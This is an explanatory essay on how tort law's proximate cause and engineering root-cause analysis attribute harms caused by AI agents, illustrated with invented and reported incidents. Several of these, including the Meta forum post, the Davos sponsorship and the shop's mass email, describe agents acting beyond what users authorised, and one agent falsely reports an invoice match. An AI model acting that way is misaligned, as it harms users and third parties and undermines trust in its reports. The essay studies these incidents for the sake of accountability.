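# Legal proximate cause and engineering root cause in attributing AI failures

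## What is being attributed when an AI agent causes harm?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps, using tools and acting on other systems without a person carrying out each step. For example, it can search a database, change a file or send an email. When an agent causes harm, a court asks whose conduct is closely enough connected to the harm to hold them liable. Lawyers call this required connection proximate cause. A safety engineer asks which underlying condition to correct so that the harm does not recur, and calls that condition the root cause. Because they ask different questions, the court and the engineer can name different causes even when they agree on all the facts.

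In an invented case, a furniture shop subscribes to an agent that a software company sells for office work. The office manager types "tidy up the customer list" and goes home. The agent can edit the customer database and send email from the shop's account. Looking for duplicates, it finds two records that share a surname and an old address, takes them for one person, merges them, and emails the merged record to both contacts with a request to confirm it. The records belong to a divorced couple. The woman had moved and kept her new address secret from her former husband, who now has it. She moves again at her own expense and sees a doctor about anxiety.

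Several explanations are true at once. The model mistook two people for one. Nobody had set up an approval step, so the email went out unread. The agent had permission to send mail, which tidying a list does not require. The instruction was also vague, and "mark possible duplicates and change nothing" would have been much safer. Correcting any one of these would very probably have kept the husband from learning the address. A perfect log of the agent's run would show that all four explanations are true, but not which one is "the" cause. The reason for picking one comes from what the person asking wants to do next.

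*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) comes close to saying so. It sorts the causes of agent incidents into system factors (training, standing instructions, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information available) and cognitive errors (failures in how the agent understands, decides or acts). In the shop's case, the mistaken merger is a cognitive error, while the vague instruction and the needless mail access are contextual factors. The paper treats cognitive errors as arising from system and contextual factors, although the error is tempting to choose as the cause because it is closest to the harm. It also acknowledges that system and contextual factors can be hard to separate, and advises analysts to classify a factor in whichever way best helps them find a fix. That advice is sensible for an engineer, but a judge would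 have no reason to follow it.

Something similar happened at Meta in March 2026. DigiconAsia reports that an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question and suggest a fix, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and when the colleague followed it, large volumes of company and user-related data were exposed to unauthorised engineers for about two hours. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Meta confirmed the incident and said the data did not leave the company. Because a person acted on the agent's advice, the list of possible causes is longer here. It includes the unapproved post, the bad advice, the colleague's trust in it, and the permissions that let one engineer's change expose so much.

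### The parties around an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, acknowledges. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a good practical guide in the criteria it used to choose 30 widely used products. A system had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer, and handle instructions that lack detail. The ability to change things matters most for liability because an agent can cause harm directly, while a chatbot mostly causes harm when somebody acts on what it wrote.

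IMDA also separates an agent's action-space (what its tools and permissions allow) from its autonomy (how much it decides for itself about reaching the goal). The shop's agent had too much of both. Its mail access widened its action-space, and it was left to make almost every decision because the instruction was only five words long and nobody checked the result.

Several organisations stand behind the agent. The *model developer* trains the underlying AI model. The *deployer*, which in the invented case is the software company, builds that model into a product or service and offers or operates it. The *user* gives the agent its task and access, as the shop did through its manager. The *infrastructure provider* runs the systems the agent acts on, such as the host of the shop's database and mail. The injured woman, who had once bought a sofa, had none of these roles and never chose to deal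 with an agent.

Other writers divide the chain into more roles. IMDA separates the firms that provide platforms, tools and finished agent systems from the organisation that deploys an agent, and notes that one organisation may have several roles. OpenAI is both model developer and deployer of its ChatGPT agent. In the March incident, Meta was both deployer and user. More often, different companies hold these roles. Staufer and colleagues found that outside the leading AI companies and the Chinese developers, most products in their index ran mainly on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

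This division makes it hard to attribute even a missing approval step to anyone. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers build agents by filling in templates, and the agents run on OpenAI's models. Approval is on by default, but the customer can change that while building the agent, and agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues call the result a "joint product" of the platform and the business user, neither of whom can fully see or control what the other contributed. If the furniture shop's agent came from such a platform, the missing step might be attributed to the shop for choosing to leave it out, or to the software company for making that choice so easy.

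Lawmakers have mostly assumed a simpler arrangement, in which a developer builds the AI system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. Srinivasan, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal in 2026, finds this assumption in California's AB 316. Since January 2026, the statute has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It does not specify how to divide the loss among these parties, which is even harder when one company's agent hands work to another's.

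### What a tort claim has to prove

A tort is an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm, and tort law provides remedies for such harms, mostly money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), tort law has at least three purposes: to compensate the injured, deter harmful conduct and punish wrongdoers. The most common tort claim is negligence, or carelessness. In *Quiroz v. ALCOA*, the Arizona Supreme Court lists what the plaintiff must prove: a duty to meet some standard of care, a breach of that standard, a causal connection between the breach and the injury, and actual damage. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, counted perhaps two American states that did not use this four-part account.

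Causation is only one of the four elements of negligence, so the woman in the invented case could prove it and still lose. If she sues the software company, it may argue that it owed a duty of care to its customer, the shop, but not to her. Her case on breach is stronger. IMDA lists sending communications among the irreversible actions for which organisations should consider requiring human approval, and it recommends blocking a risky tool rather than just telling the agent not to use it. That guidance does not bind an American court, but it is some evidence of what a careful company does. Damage is a more difficult element for her because American courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the cost of a second move looks much like that kind of loss. A judgment for the software company would mean only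 that an element was missing, so the company could still have played a part in what happened.

Under strict product liability, a seller can be liable no matter how careful it was. In American law, broadly, the plaintiff must show that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. One common justification is that a business can better bear or insure against the loss than the injured consumer. This is a reason to make the business pay, and it has little to do with whether the business behaved badly.

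Such a claim requires the AI agent to count as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the European Union's new product liability law, names software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, though courts must presume some of these in certain circumstances. The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built in, which could include the developer of the model in a deployer's product. The directive compensates natural persons only for death and personal injury, damage to property other than property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used professionally. Data leaks are not on this list, so for the disclosure of her address alone, the woman would have to rely on data protection law or national tort law,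 both of which the directive leaves in place. Her anxiety would be covered if it amounted to medically recognised damage to her psychological health.

### What a safety investigation is for

A safety investigation collects the facts of an accident to prevent the next one. Aviation has the most settled model. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the facts, conditions and circumstances of an accident, uses them to name one or more "probable causes", and issues safety recommendations, according to *NTSB Investigation Process*. Under federal regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* (2025), these investigations are fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties" and are not meant to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, similarly makes prevention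 the sole objective and requires any proceedings to apportion blame or liability to be separate from the investigation, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015).

The NTSB's job includes determining causes, but these are not findings of liability. Investigators can also study a hazard before it injures anyone. If the husband's old email address had been dead, the message would have bounced and the woman would have had nothing to sue over, but the shop's agent would have been just as dangerous. Ezell and colleagues intend their framework to cover such hazards as well as actual incidents. Investigating causes this way is much newer for AI than for aviation. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, a draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI called for root-cause analysis of incidents, but nobody in the EU had yet described how to conduct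 one or what information to base it on.

### Four questions inside "who caused it?"

The question "who caused it?" usually combines four others: what happened, who is to blame, who pays, and what should change. The answers can point to different parties.

A judge and an engineer should in principle agree on what happened, because that is a question of evidence. When an AI agent is involved, they may have very little evidence. Staufer and colleagues found detailed traces of the agent's actions in ten of the 30 products in their index. For many of the business products, they could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs.

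Blame depends on whose conduct fell short of what others could fairly expect. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, retells a New York Times report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not pay it, and in the end paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao looks for the point where the agent went beyond the task Heyneman had authorised, which included arranging access but not committing him to a major payment. This seems right but incomplete, because someone still has to decide whether the designers were at fault for letting the agent promise money without asking, or whether the user was partly at fault for leaving it to negotiate overnight.

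Someone who did nothing blameworthy can still have to pay, as regularly happens under strict liability. Employers also generally pay for torts that employees commit in the course of their work, so the shop might have to pay for its manager's carelessness even if its own rules were excellent. Who ought to pay is partly a political choice, so the facts of a particular incident can't settle it alone. For AI, that choice is still open. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, and that one of them compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in the house. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook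 in its AI Act.

The party that should make a change may be one that nobody would blame or hold liable. The company that hosts the shop's email did nothing wrong, but it might have stopped this email, and the same email from every other shop on its service, by holding automated messages that contained a home address until a person released them. An investigator can recommend that change along with a better model, a compulsory approval step, narrower access and clearer instructions, because one recommendation does not rule out another. A court must instead decide who bears a single loss.

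These questions are harder to keep apart because tort law aims to deter harm as well as compensate for it. A judge who makes the software company pay is also trying to prevent the next misdirected email, by giving the company a reason to find and fix the fault. The investigator tries to prevent it by finding the fault directly, and leaves others to decide who pays. Which way of choosing causes prevents more harm from AI agents, and can people use both on the same incident without one interfering with the other?

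## How does tort law decide what counts as a cause?

A court first asks whether the defendant's conduct helped to produce the harm, which lawyers call factual cause. It then considers proximate cause, a name that misleads people. In *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009), the Iowa Supreme Court noted that jurors tend to understand "proximate cause" as the one cause nearest to the harm in time or place. In law, a harm can have several proximate causes, and some may occur long before the harm.

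American courts take much of their wording from the Restatements, which are summaries of the common law published by the American Law Institute. The Institute is a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, so a Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. According to Steenson (2023), the Third Restatement's 2010 volume on physical and emotional harm makes the but-for test the standard for causation and replaces "proximate cause" with "scope of liability". Many judges still use the old term.

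### Factual cause

Under the but-for test, conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had behaved properly and everything else had stayed the same. Several people's conduct can meet the test at once. In the invented case of the furniture shop, whose agent emailed a woman's secret address to her former husband, the vague instruction, the unnecessary mail access and the missing approval step each probably meet it. Under the commentary in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, pointing to other causes, whether innocent or wrongful, does not help a defendant at this stage.

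It can be hard to know what would have happened in the imagined version. Suppose the software company was careless to sell the agent without an approval step, but the shop's manager would have clicked "approve" without reading the email, so it would have gone out anyway. The missing step would not be a factual cause of the harm, and the woman could not recover damages from the company on that ground, however careless the omission was. An engineer would probably still want the step, along with some way of getting the manager to read each email before approving it.

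The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough to produce the harm. If two fires start separately, merge, and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, removing only one fire would not have saved the house, so under the test neither caused the loss. Minnesota's highest court rejected that result in the *Anderson* case of 1920, in which a fire from a railway engine had joined another of uncertain origin. Section 27 of the Third Restatement adopts the *Anderson* approach, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2022) explains. Under that section, each of several acts counts as a factual cause if it alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time.

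Sebok (2024) reads section 27 as covering cases where a wrongful cause coincides with another cause, whether wrongful or innocent. Liability is much easier to justify when both causes are wrongful, because otherwise each wrongdoer could escape it by blaming the other. If lightning started the second fire, the owner receives money for a house that would have burned down anyway, and lawyers still disagree about whether that is right.

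Courts once handled such cases by asking whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The phrase was vague, and courts began using it in cases that did not need it. Garmisa (2021) reports that Massachusetts's highest court now prefers the but-for test for most cases, including those with several alleged causes. That test seems right for most incidents involving AI agents. They usually have many contributors, but each was needed, unlike either of the two fires.

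A more general solution is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in the 1980s from an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions, all actually present, that was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without it. For the house, one such set contains the first fire, the wind and the dry timber. The wind and timber would not have burned the house without the first fire, so the first fire is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the second fire, using a set that contains it instead of the first.

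The NESS test also covers cases that section 27, read literally, leaves out. Suppose three shops' agents flood a booking server with requests at the same moment, and any two of the floods would crash it. No single flood was necessary, because the other two would have been enough, and none was sufficient alone. But the first and second floods together form a sufficient set, and removing the first leaves too little to crash the server. The first flood is therefore a cause, and the other two are causes for the same reason.

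The test is harder to apply to an agent's own behaviour. A court has to know which conditions were sufficient, and a language model can respond differently to the same input on different runs. If the shop's setup made the misdirected email 30 per cent likely, the setup was not strictly sufficient for it. The but-for test is easier to apply here, because the agent could not have sent the email without mail access.

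### Foreseeability and risk

Factual cause is too broad a test to settle who pays for a harm. Open Casebook's *Proximate Cause (Scope of Responsibility)*, a collection of teaching cases, gives the example of a driver who carelessly backs into a parked Porsche. The car's owner, a trauma surgeon, has to wait for a taxi, and a patient dies under the care of a less experienced doctor. The collision may well be a but-for cause of the death, but few people would make the driver pay for the death.

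The best-known American case on the limit is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). A railway guard pushed a man to help him onto a moving train, and the man dropped a parcel of fireworks wrapped in newspaper. The explosion knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and they struck Helen Palsgraf. She won at trial, but New York's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three. Chief Judge Cardozo held for the majority that the guard had done her no wrong, because nothing about the parcel suggested danger to someone standing so far away. This was strictly a ruling on duty, and Cardozo called the law of causation "foreign to the case before us". Judge Andrews dissented and would have upheld the verdict. He thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, so the limit had to come from proximate cause.

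Cardozo asked who might foreseeably suffer harm. In *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), the Privy Council, then Australia's final court of appeal, asked whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. Lawyers call the case *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. In 1951 the charterer's crew carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf about 600 feet away where Morts Dock was refitting another ship. The dock's works manager stopped the welding, made enquiries, decided that the oil would not burn in the open, and let work resume. Two days after the spill, molten metal fell from the wharf onto floating cotton waste, which set the oil alight, and the wharf burned.

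The trial judge found that the charterer could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The Australian courts still held it liable for the fire, because under *Polemis*, an English decision of 1921, careless people were liable for every direct consequence, foreseeable or not. The Privy Council rejected *Polemis* and ruled for the charterer, holding that the damage had to be of a kind that a reasonable person should have foreseen. The oil had also foreseeably fouled the dock's slipways, but that did not make the charterer liable for the fire.

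This rule can be hard to apply. In 1966 the Privy Council held the same charterer liable to the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire, because the evidence this time showed that a competent ship's engineer would have seen a small risk of fire. *Foreseeability Conventions* recounts critics' long-standing complaint that a judge can describe almost any consequence as foreseeable or unforeseeable. California's highest court joked in 1989 about "clear judicial days on which a court can foresee forever". Owen (2009) cites his own earlier judgment that foreseeability is nearly meaningless for deciding the scope of liability in actual cases.

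Section 29 of the Third Restatement sets a more precise test, limiting liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In the Restatement's example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Giving her the gun was careless because she might shoot somebody. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe, because the gun was no heavier or more awkward than other things a child of her age might carry.

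The Iowa Supreme Court adopted this risk test in *Thompson*. A couple had taken a trampoline apart and left the pieces unsecured about 38 feet from a country road. Some weeks later, a storm blew the top onto the road, and a pastor who swerved to avoid it rolled his car. The lower court had dismissed the case because it thought nobody could have foreseen the crash. Under the risk test, a judge first lists the harms that could lead a jury to call the conduct careless, then checks whether the actual harm is among them. A car crash is an obvious danger of leaving large, light objects loose beside a road, so the court sent the case back for trial.

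The shop's email can illustrate both the foreseeability test and the risk test. Assume that the software company was careless because unreviewed messages might carry private information to the wrong people. If the former husband goes to the new address and breaks the woman's wrist, both tests allow liability, because people keep addresses secret to prevent that kind of harm. Now suppose that she breaks her wrist by falling downstairs while reading the email on her phone. The but-for test is met, because without the company's carelessness there would have been no email to read. A court that asked only about foreseeability might allow this claim too, since people looking at phones do fall. The claim fails under the risk test because a correct email would have created the same danger. If the phone had a hidden defect and exploded when the message arrived, both tests would rule out liability.

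A careful judge can reconcile the foreseeability test with the risk test by considering only the foreseeable risks that made the conduct careless. The risk test improves on foreseeability by making that step explicit, but it leaves some of the freedom that critics of foreseeability object to, because somebody still has to describe the risk. A broad description, such as "private information reaches the wrong person", covers many more injuries than a narrow one, such as "a violent man finds his former wife".

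### When somebody else acts afterwards

In the broken-wrist case, the husband's attack came after the company's carelessness and was far worse. A later act that helps produce the harm is an intervening act. If it ends the earlier party's liability, lawyers call it a superseding cause. Justia's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense*, which reproduces a California jury instruction with notes, defines such a cause as one that frees the earlier party from liability even if that party's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm.

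Section 34 of the Third Restatement applies the risk test to these cases too. When an independent act or a force of nature is also a factual cause, the earlier party remains liable for harms that result from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful. The husband's crime would therefore not relieve the software company of liability, because the risk of such an attack is one of the reasons for keeping the address private. A Colorado appeals court reasoned similarly in the case of a man who was hurt while going to the aid of a cab driver. According to the Colorado Supreme Court (2024), it held that even a crime need not break the chain of causation if the crime was foreseeable and the harm was within the foreseeable risks of the defendant's conduct.

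Crimes sometimes break the chain of causation. In *Al-Hourani v. Ashley* (1997), a North Carolina case in the Open Casebook collection, a petrol station had allegedly sold petrol in an antifreeze container, against state safety rules. Two men took the petrol and used it to burn Walid Al-Hourani. The court dismissed the claim against the seller because the container rules existed to prevent accidents in storing a dangerous liquid, and the attackers could have used petrol from an approved can.

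*Proximate Cause Explained* (Knobe and Shapiro, 2021) retells the case of a New York shopkeeper who sold an air rifle to 13-year-old Richard Kevans in 1924, when the law forbade sales to anyone under 16. The boy's mother tried to return the rifle, but the shopkeeper refused, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found it, and while he and a friend were at target practice, a shot hit a seven-year-old, who lost the sight in one eye. The shopkeeper had to pay $23,000. The court explained that the "active force" of the sale had never come to rest, which Knobe and Shapiro reasonably find impossible to follow. The risk test gives a simpler explanation. The law against selling air rifles to children exists because children shoot people by accident, and hiding the rifle for a while did not change that risk.

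A later actor's ordinary carelessness is even less likely to free an earlier wrongdoer. Under the older Restatement rules that California follows, a negligent act is not a superseding cause if the first party should have realised that someone might act that way. A deliberate, well-meant choice does not always break the causal chain either. In *Wagner v. International Railway* (1921), a man walked 445 feet along a dark railway trestle to look for his cousin, who had fallen from a crowded car, and then fell himself. The railway argued that he had time to think and chose the danger. Cardozo answered that "danger invites rescue" and ordered a new trial.

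All of these later actors were people, and an AI agent's own act raises separate problems. But a deployer will probably struggle to escape liability by blaming a user's mistake if deploying the product was careless precisely because users make that mistake.

### Proving the case and dividing the loss

The plaintiff normally has to prove factual cause by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. *Edwards v. Honeywell* (1995) shows how hard that can be. Honeywell's alarm centre had the wrong fire department on file for a customer's house, so it took about four minutes instead of 45 seconds to alert the right one to a fire. The floor later collapsed under David Edwards, a firefighter, and he died. Judge Posner called it "highly speculative" whether an extra three minutes and 15 seconds would have saved him, since that depended on how far the crew would have got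 in that time. The court decided the case on duty, but a plaintiff would face the same difficulty in proving that a faster alert would have let an engineer stop an AI agent.

Courts sometimes move this burden to the defendants. Under section 28 of the American Law Institute's 2005 draft of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, the plaintiff must sue all the parties who wrongfully exposed them to the risk and show that at least one of them caused the harm. If the plaintiff cannot reasonably be expected to prove which one, each defendant must prove that it was not the cause. This could help someone injured by an agent from one of several careless companies, but it would not help them prove that any of the companies had been careless.

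When more than one party is liable, a jury applying comparative fault gives each party a percentage of responsibility, and a careless plaintiff usually recovers less. Under joint and several liability, the plaintiff can collect the whole compensatory award from any one liable defendant, who may then seek contributions from the others. Under several-only liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so if one has no money, the plaintiff bears that defendant's share of the loss. Florida uses several-only liability for most negligence and product cases.

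*Benavides v. Tesla* was such a case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. According to Electrek, McGee bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had done too little to keep them watching the road. On that theory, McGee's inattention was the risk that made the product defective, so it could hardly relieve Tesla of liability. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

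The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was 33%, or $42.57 million, and McGee's was $86.43 million. Tesla alone was liable for the $200 million in punitive damages, because punitive damages punish a particular defendant and are not split by these percentages. Claims Journal (2026) gives the compensatory awards as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, but these are only Tesla's shares. Dividing each by 0.33 gives full awards of about $59 million and $70 million, which add up to the $129 million.

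| | Several-only liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages collectible from Tesla | $42.57 million | up to $129 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $242.57 million | up to $329 million |

The right-hand column is hypothetical and leaves out any credit for McGee's settlement with the plaintiffs before trial. Under the several-only rule, the plaintiffs will get only that settlement, whatever its size, toward McGee's $86.43 million share. The choice of rule affects far more money than a modest change in the percentages would, because each percentage point of responsibility is worth only $1.29 million in compensation.

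The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit was still pending in August. In July the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged the court to throw out the whole award (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishment made no sense when the jury had found the driver primarily responsible. That argument is weak, since a company can behave very badly and still have contributed less than a reckless driver. The foundation also argued that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible at all, which addresses the real issue.

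Electrek reports that several states have also complained that the trial court did not apply Florida's cap of three dollars in punitive damages for each dollar of compensation. If the cap applies, its effect depends on whether the court counts the compensation before or after dividing it by fault. Three times the full $129 million is $387 million, which would leave the punitive award unchanged, while three times Tesla's own share is about $127.7 million, which would cut the award by more than a third.

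### Is proximate cause just policy?

Judge Andrews admitted in *Palsgraf* that the law stops tracing consequences at some point because of convenience, public policy and "a rough sense of justice", which he called "practical politics". The legal realists, a movement of American lawyers who doubted that legal rules explain what judges do, went further. According to Knobe and Shapiro, they held that a judge first decides who ought to pay and then calls that party's conduct the proximate cause. Prosser and Keeton, who wrote a leading American textbook on torts, suggested that "responsible cause" would be a better name for proximate cause.

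Some cases supported the realists. In one, a city had left a dangerous excavation open, a second party carelessly forced the plaintiff into it, and the court treated the city as a cause of the injury. In another, someone pushed the plaintiff in on purpose, and the court did not treat the city as a cause. The hazard was the same in both cases, but the other person behaved worse in the second, so the different rulings look like a moral judgment about who deserves to pay.

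Hart and Honoré gave a good reply in *Causation in the Law* (1959). People who know no law also distinguish causes from background conditions, and they do it in fairly regular ways. They name what was abnormal, so they say that a dropped cigarette, not the oxygen in the air, caused a forest fire. They also tend to trace the cause no further back than a free and deliberate act intended to bring about the harm. If a stranger pours petrol on the smouldering cigarette, most people will say the stranger caused the fire. On this view, the judges reached different results in the two excavation cases by following ordinary causal judgement, and did not need to decide first who should pay.

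That explains the excavation cases at least as well as the realists do. It explains the husband's attack less well, because the attack was also free and deliberate and yet would not relieve the software company of liability. Hart and Honoré accepted that a person can be liable for giving someone else the opportunity to do harm, especially where a duty exists to guard against that harm. But their account then depends partly on policy, because policy helps determine which harms a duty is meant to guard against.

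Experiments partly support both sides. Knobe and Shapiro describe a study in which a receptionist keeps pens that administrative assistants are allowed to take but professors are not. A professor and an assistant each take one, and later there is no pen left for an important message. Both actions were necessary for the problem, and both were common in that office. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem and the assistant did not. Knobe and Shapiro conclude that people judge first whether an action was abnormal, which includes whether it broke a rule, then whether it was a cause, and only then who should be liable. In this account, causal judgments help determine liability, as Hart and Honoré thought, but they already include a judgment about how people ought to behave.

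The experiments mostly measured how strongly people rated something as a cause, while a court must decide whether a party is liable at all. Even so, this middle position fits the cases better than either extreme. It also suggests that attributions of harm by AI agents will be unstable for a while, because people have not yet settled what is normal. If most businesses let their agents send email without human review, a jury may see the manager's vague instruction as the unusual factor in the shop's case. Once approval steps become standard, a jury would be more likely to choose the missing approval step.

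## How does root-cause analysis decide what counts as a cause?

Engineers start with much the same but-for test as courts. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) counts an event or condition as a cause if correcting it would have prevented the unwanted outcome. A court then narrows the list of causes by asking who should be liable, while NASA's investigators trace each cause back to the conditions that would keep producing similar failures, and call those the root causes.

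NASA gives the example of a blown fuse that puts out the lights. Somebody can replace the fuse and repair the short circuit that blew it. But if the wiring wasn't maintained because the budget was too small, other circuits will fail in the same way, so the root cause is the budget. NASA calls the blown fuse the "proximate cause", meaning the event immediately before the outcome. Jurors wrongly give the phrase the same meaning in court. NASA also uses the term "direct cause", which is less confusing.

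### From a timeline to a tree

Suppose the furniture shop also lets its agent pay suppliers. A fraudster emails an invoice for $4,800 of upholstery fabric that the shop never ordered. The agent wrongly reports that the invoice matches a purchase order. The manager reads the agent's one-line summary and approves the payment. The shop's bank holds payments above $5,000 to new payees until somebody confirms them by phone, so it sends this one without a call.

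An investigator first puts these events in order on a timeline. The American Society for Quality's *What is Root Cause Analysis (RCA)?* describes this as the usual start for a major single event such as a refinery explosion. According to the National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015), a guide for hospitals, reviewers should look for gaps in what they know, then compare what happened with what should have happened and investigate every difference. In the shop's case, the obvious unknown is whether the agent ever opened the list of orders.

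The investigator then builds a tree. In NASA's procedure, the team puts the unwanted outcome at the top and lists below it all the events, conditions and failed barriers that came immediately before. Under each of those, the team writes why it happened, then strikes out anything that fails the but-for check. The team keeps asking why until it reaches organisational factors (such as budgets, staffing or policy), a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct, or the end of the data. The organisational factors that remain at the bottom are the root causes, and NASA expects to find several.

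The but-for check has the same weakness here as in court. Suppose the manager had never learned to spot a false invoice and also had no time to read one, and either problem alone would have led to the approval. Correcting only one would not have prevented the approval, so a strict analyst would remove both from the tree. NASA partly avoids this by letting analysts keep such conditions as "contributing factors", drawn in dotted outline.

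### Five whys and the fishbone

A quicker method is to ask why the problem happened, then why that answer is true, and so on about five times. *Root Cause Analysis*, from the engineering association IEEE, traces this "five whys" method to Toyota's production system and considers it best for problems with a fairly linear chain of causes. Two teams could easily use it on the false invoice and identify different root causes.

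| | Engineers at the software company | The shop's accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the shop lose $4,800? | The agent accepted a false invoice. | The agent paid a company the shop had never dealt with. |
| Why? | It reported a matching purchase order. | It could pay anyone from the shop's main account. |
| Why? | It had not opened the list of orders. | The manager had accepted the default settings. |
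| Why? | The model hallucinated, presenting an invented match as fact. | Nobody limited its access. |

Every answer in the table is true, and both final answers pass the but-for test. The teams' analyses diverged at the first question, and neither team had any reason to return to it. The engineers will probably ask for a better model or an automatic check against the order list, while the accountant will want a list of approved payees.

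Some teams stop their analysis even sooner. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, criticizes incident reviews in which teams give "the model produced an incorrect output" as both the description of the incident and its root cause, then promise more careful monitoring. A blog is weak evidence of how common this is, but the mistake is easy to make because the sentence sounds like an explanation.

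NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Using five whys to review a simple problem* (2022) describes the five whys method as a way to conduct "a very superficial review" and says it is unsuitable as a key technique for investigating patient safety incidents in complex systems.

A cause-and-effect diagram, also called a fishbone or Ishikawa diagram, makes it harder to follow only one chain of causes. The team writes the problem at the head of the fish and draws a bone for each category of cause. IEEE lists people, processes, equipment, materials, measurements and environment. On the shop's diagram, the hallucination would go under equipment, the default settings under processes and the hurried manager under people. The two teams would then see both chains, but the diagram would not show how the causes combined.

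### Putting numbers on a fault tree

A fault tree shows how causes combine. The analyst starts with the failure and works down through logical gates. An AND gate means the failure requires all the events below the gate, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough. If the analyst can estimate how likely each event is, they can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the failure.

For the shop, all the numbers here are invented. A false invoice gets paid only if three things happen together, so they sit under an AND gate:

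- The agent mistakes the invoice for a genuine one (probability 0.02).
- The manager misses the mistake (0.1).
- No bank limit applies to the payment (0.2).

The probability of paying a false invoice is therefore 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0004, or four in every 10,000 false invoices. Halving any of the three numbers halves the result to 0.0002, and reducing any of them to zero would eliminate the risk. Halving the bank limit's failure rate reduces the risk no more than halving the agent's, even though the bank limit fails most often. The root cause therefore can't be identified from this calculation.

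The choice of which number to reduce can depend on what each fix would involve and who is able to make it. The shop might halve the last number by asking its bank for a lower limit, though this would mean a few more phone calls about genuine payments. It would struggle to halve the first, since it cannot retrain the model. The model developer could use the same tree and reasonably work on the first number instead, because a more accurate model would help every business that uses it.

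The multiplication also depends on what the manager does, because the figure of 0.1 has to be the chance that the manager misses a mistake the agent has already made. Suppose the shop measured it while the manager was comparing invoices with the order book, and the manager later began to rely on the agent's own summary. The summary repeats the agent's mistakes, so the manager now misses half of them. The risk rises fivefold to 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.002, although the model and the bank limit have not changed. An analyst who kept the old figure would expect four losses in 10,000 false invoices instead of 20.

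These numbers describe the risk before anything goes wrong. Once the shop has lost the money, all three events have happened, and the question is which of them caused the loss. Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026), in *Actual causality in fault trees*, apply Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's formal theory of causation so that fault trees, which show what can go wrong, can be used to explain why something has gone wrong. The theory adds little to the analysis of the shop's tree, because under a single AND gate every event was necessary. It matters more for a tree with an OR gate, where two sufficient causes can occur at once, like the two merging fires.

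### Swiss cheese and human error

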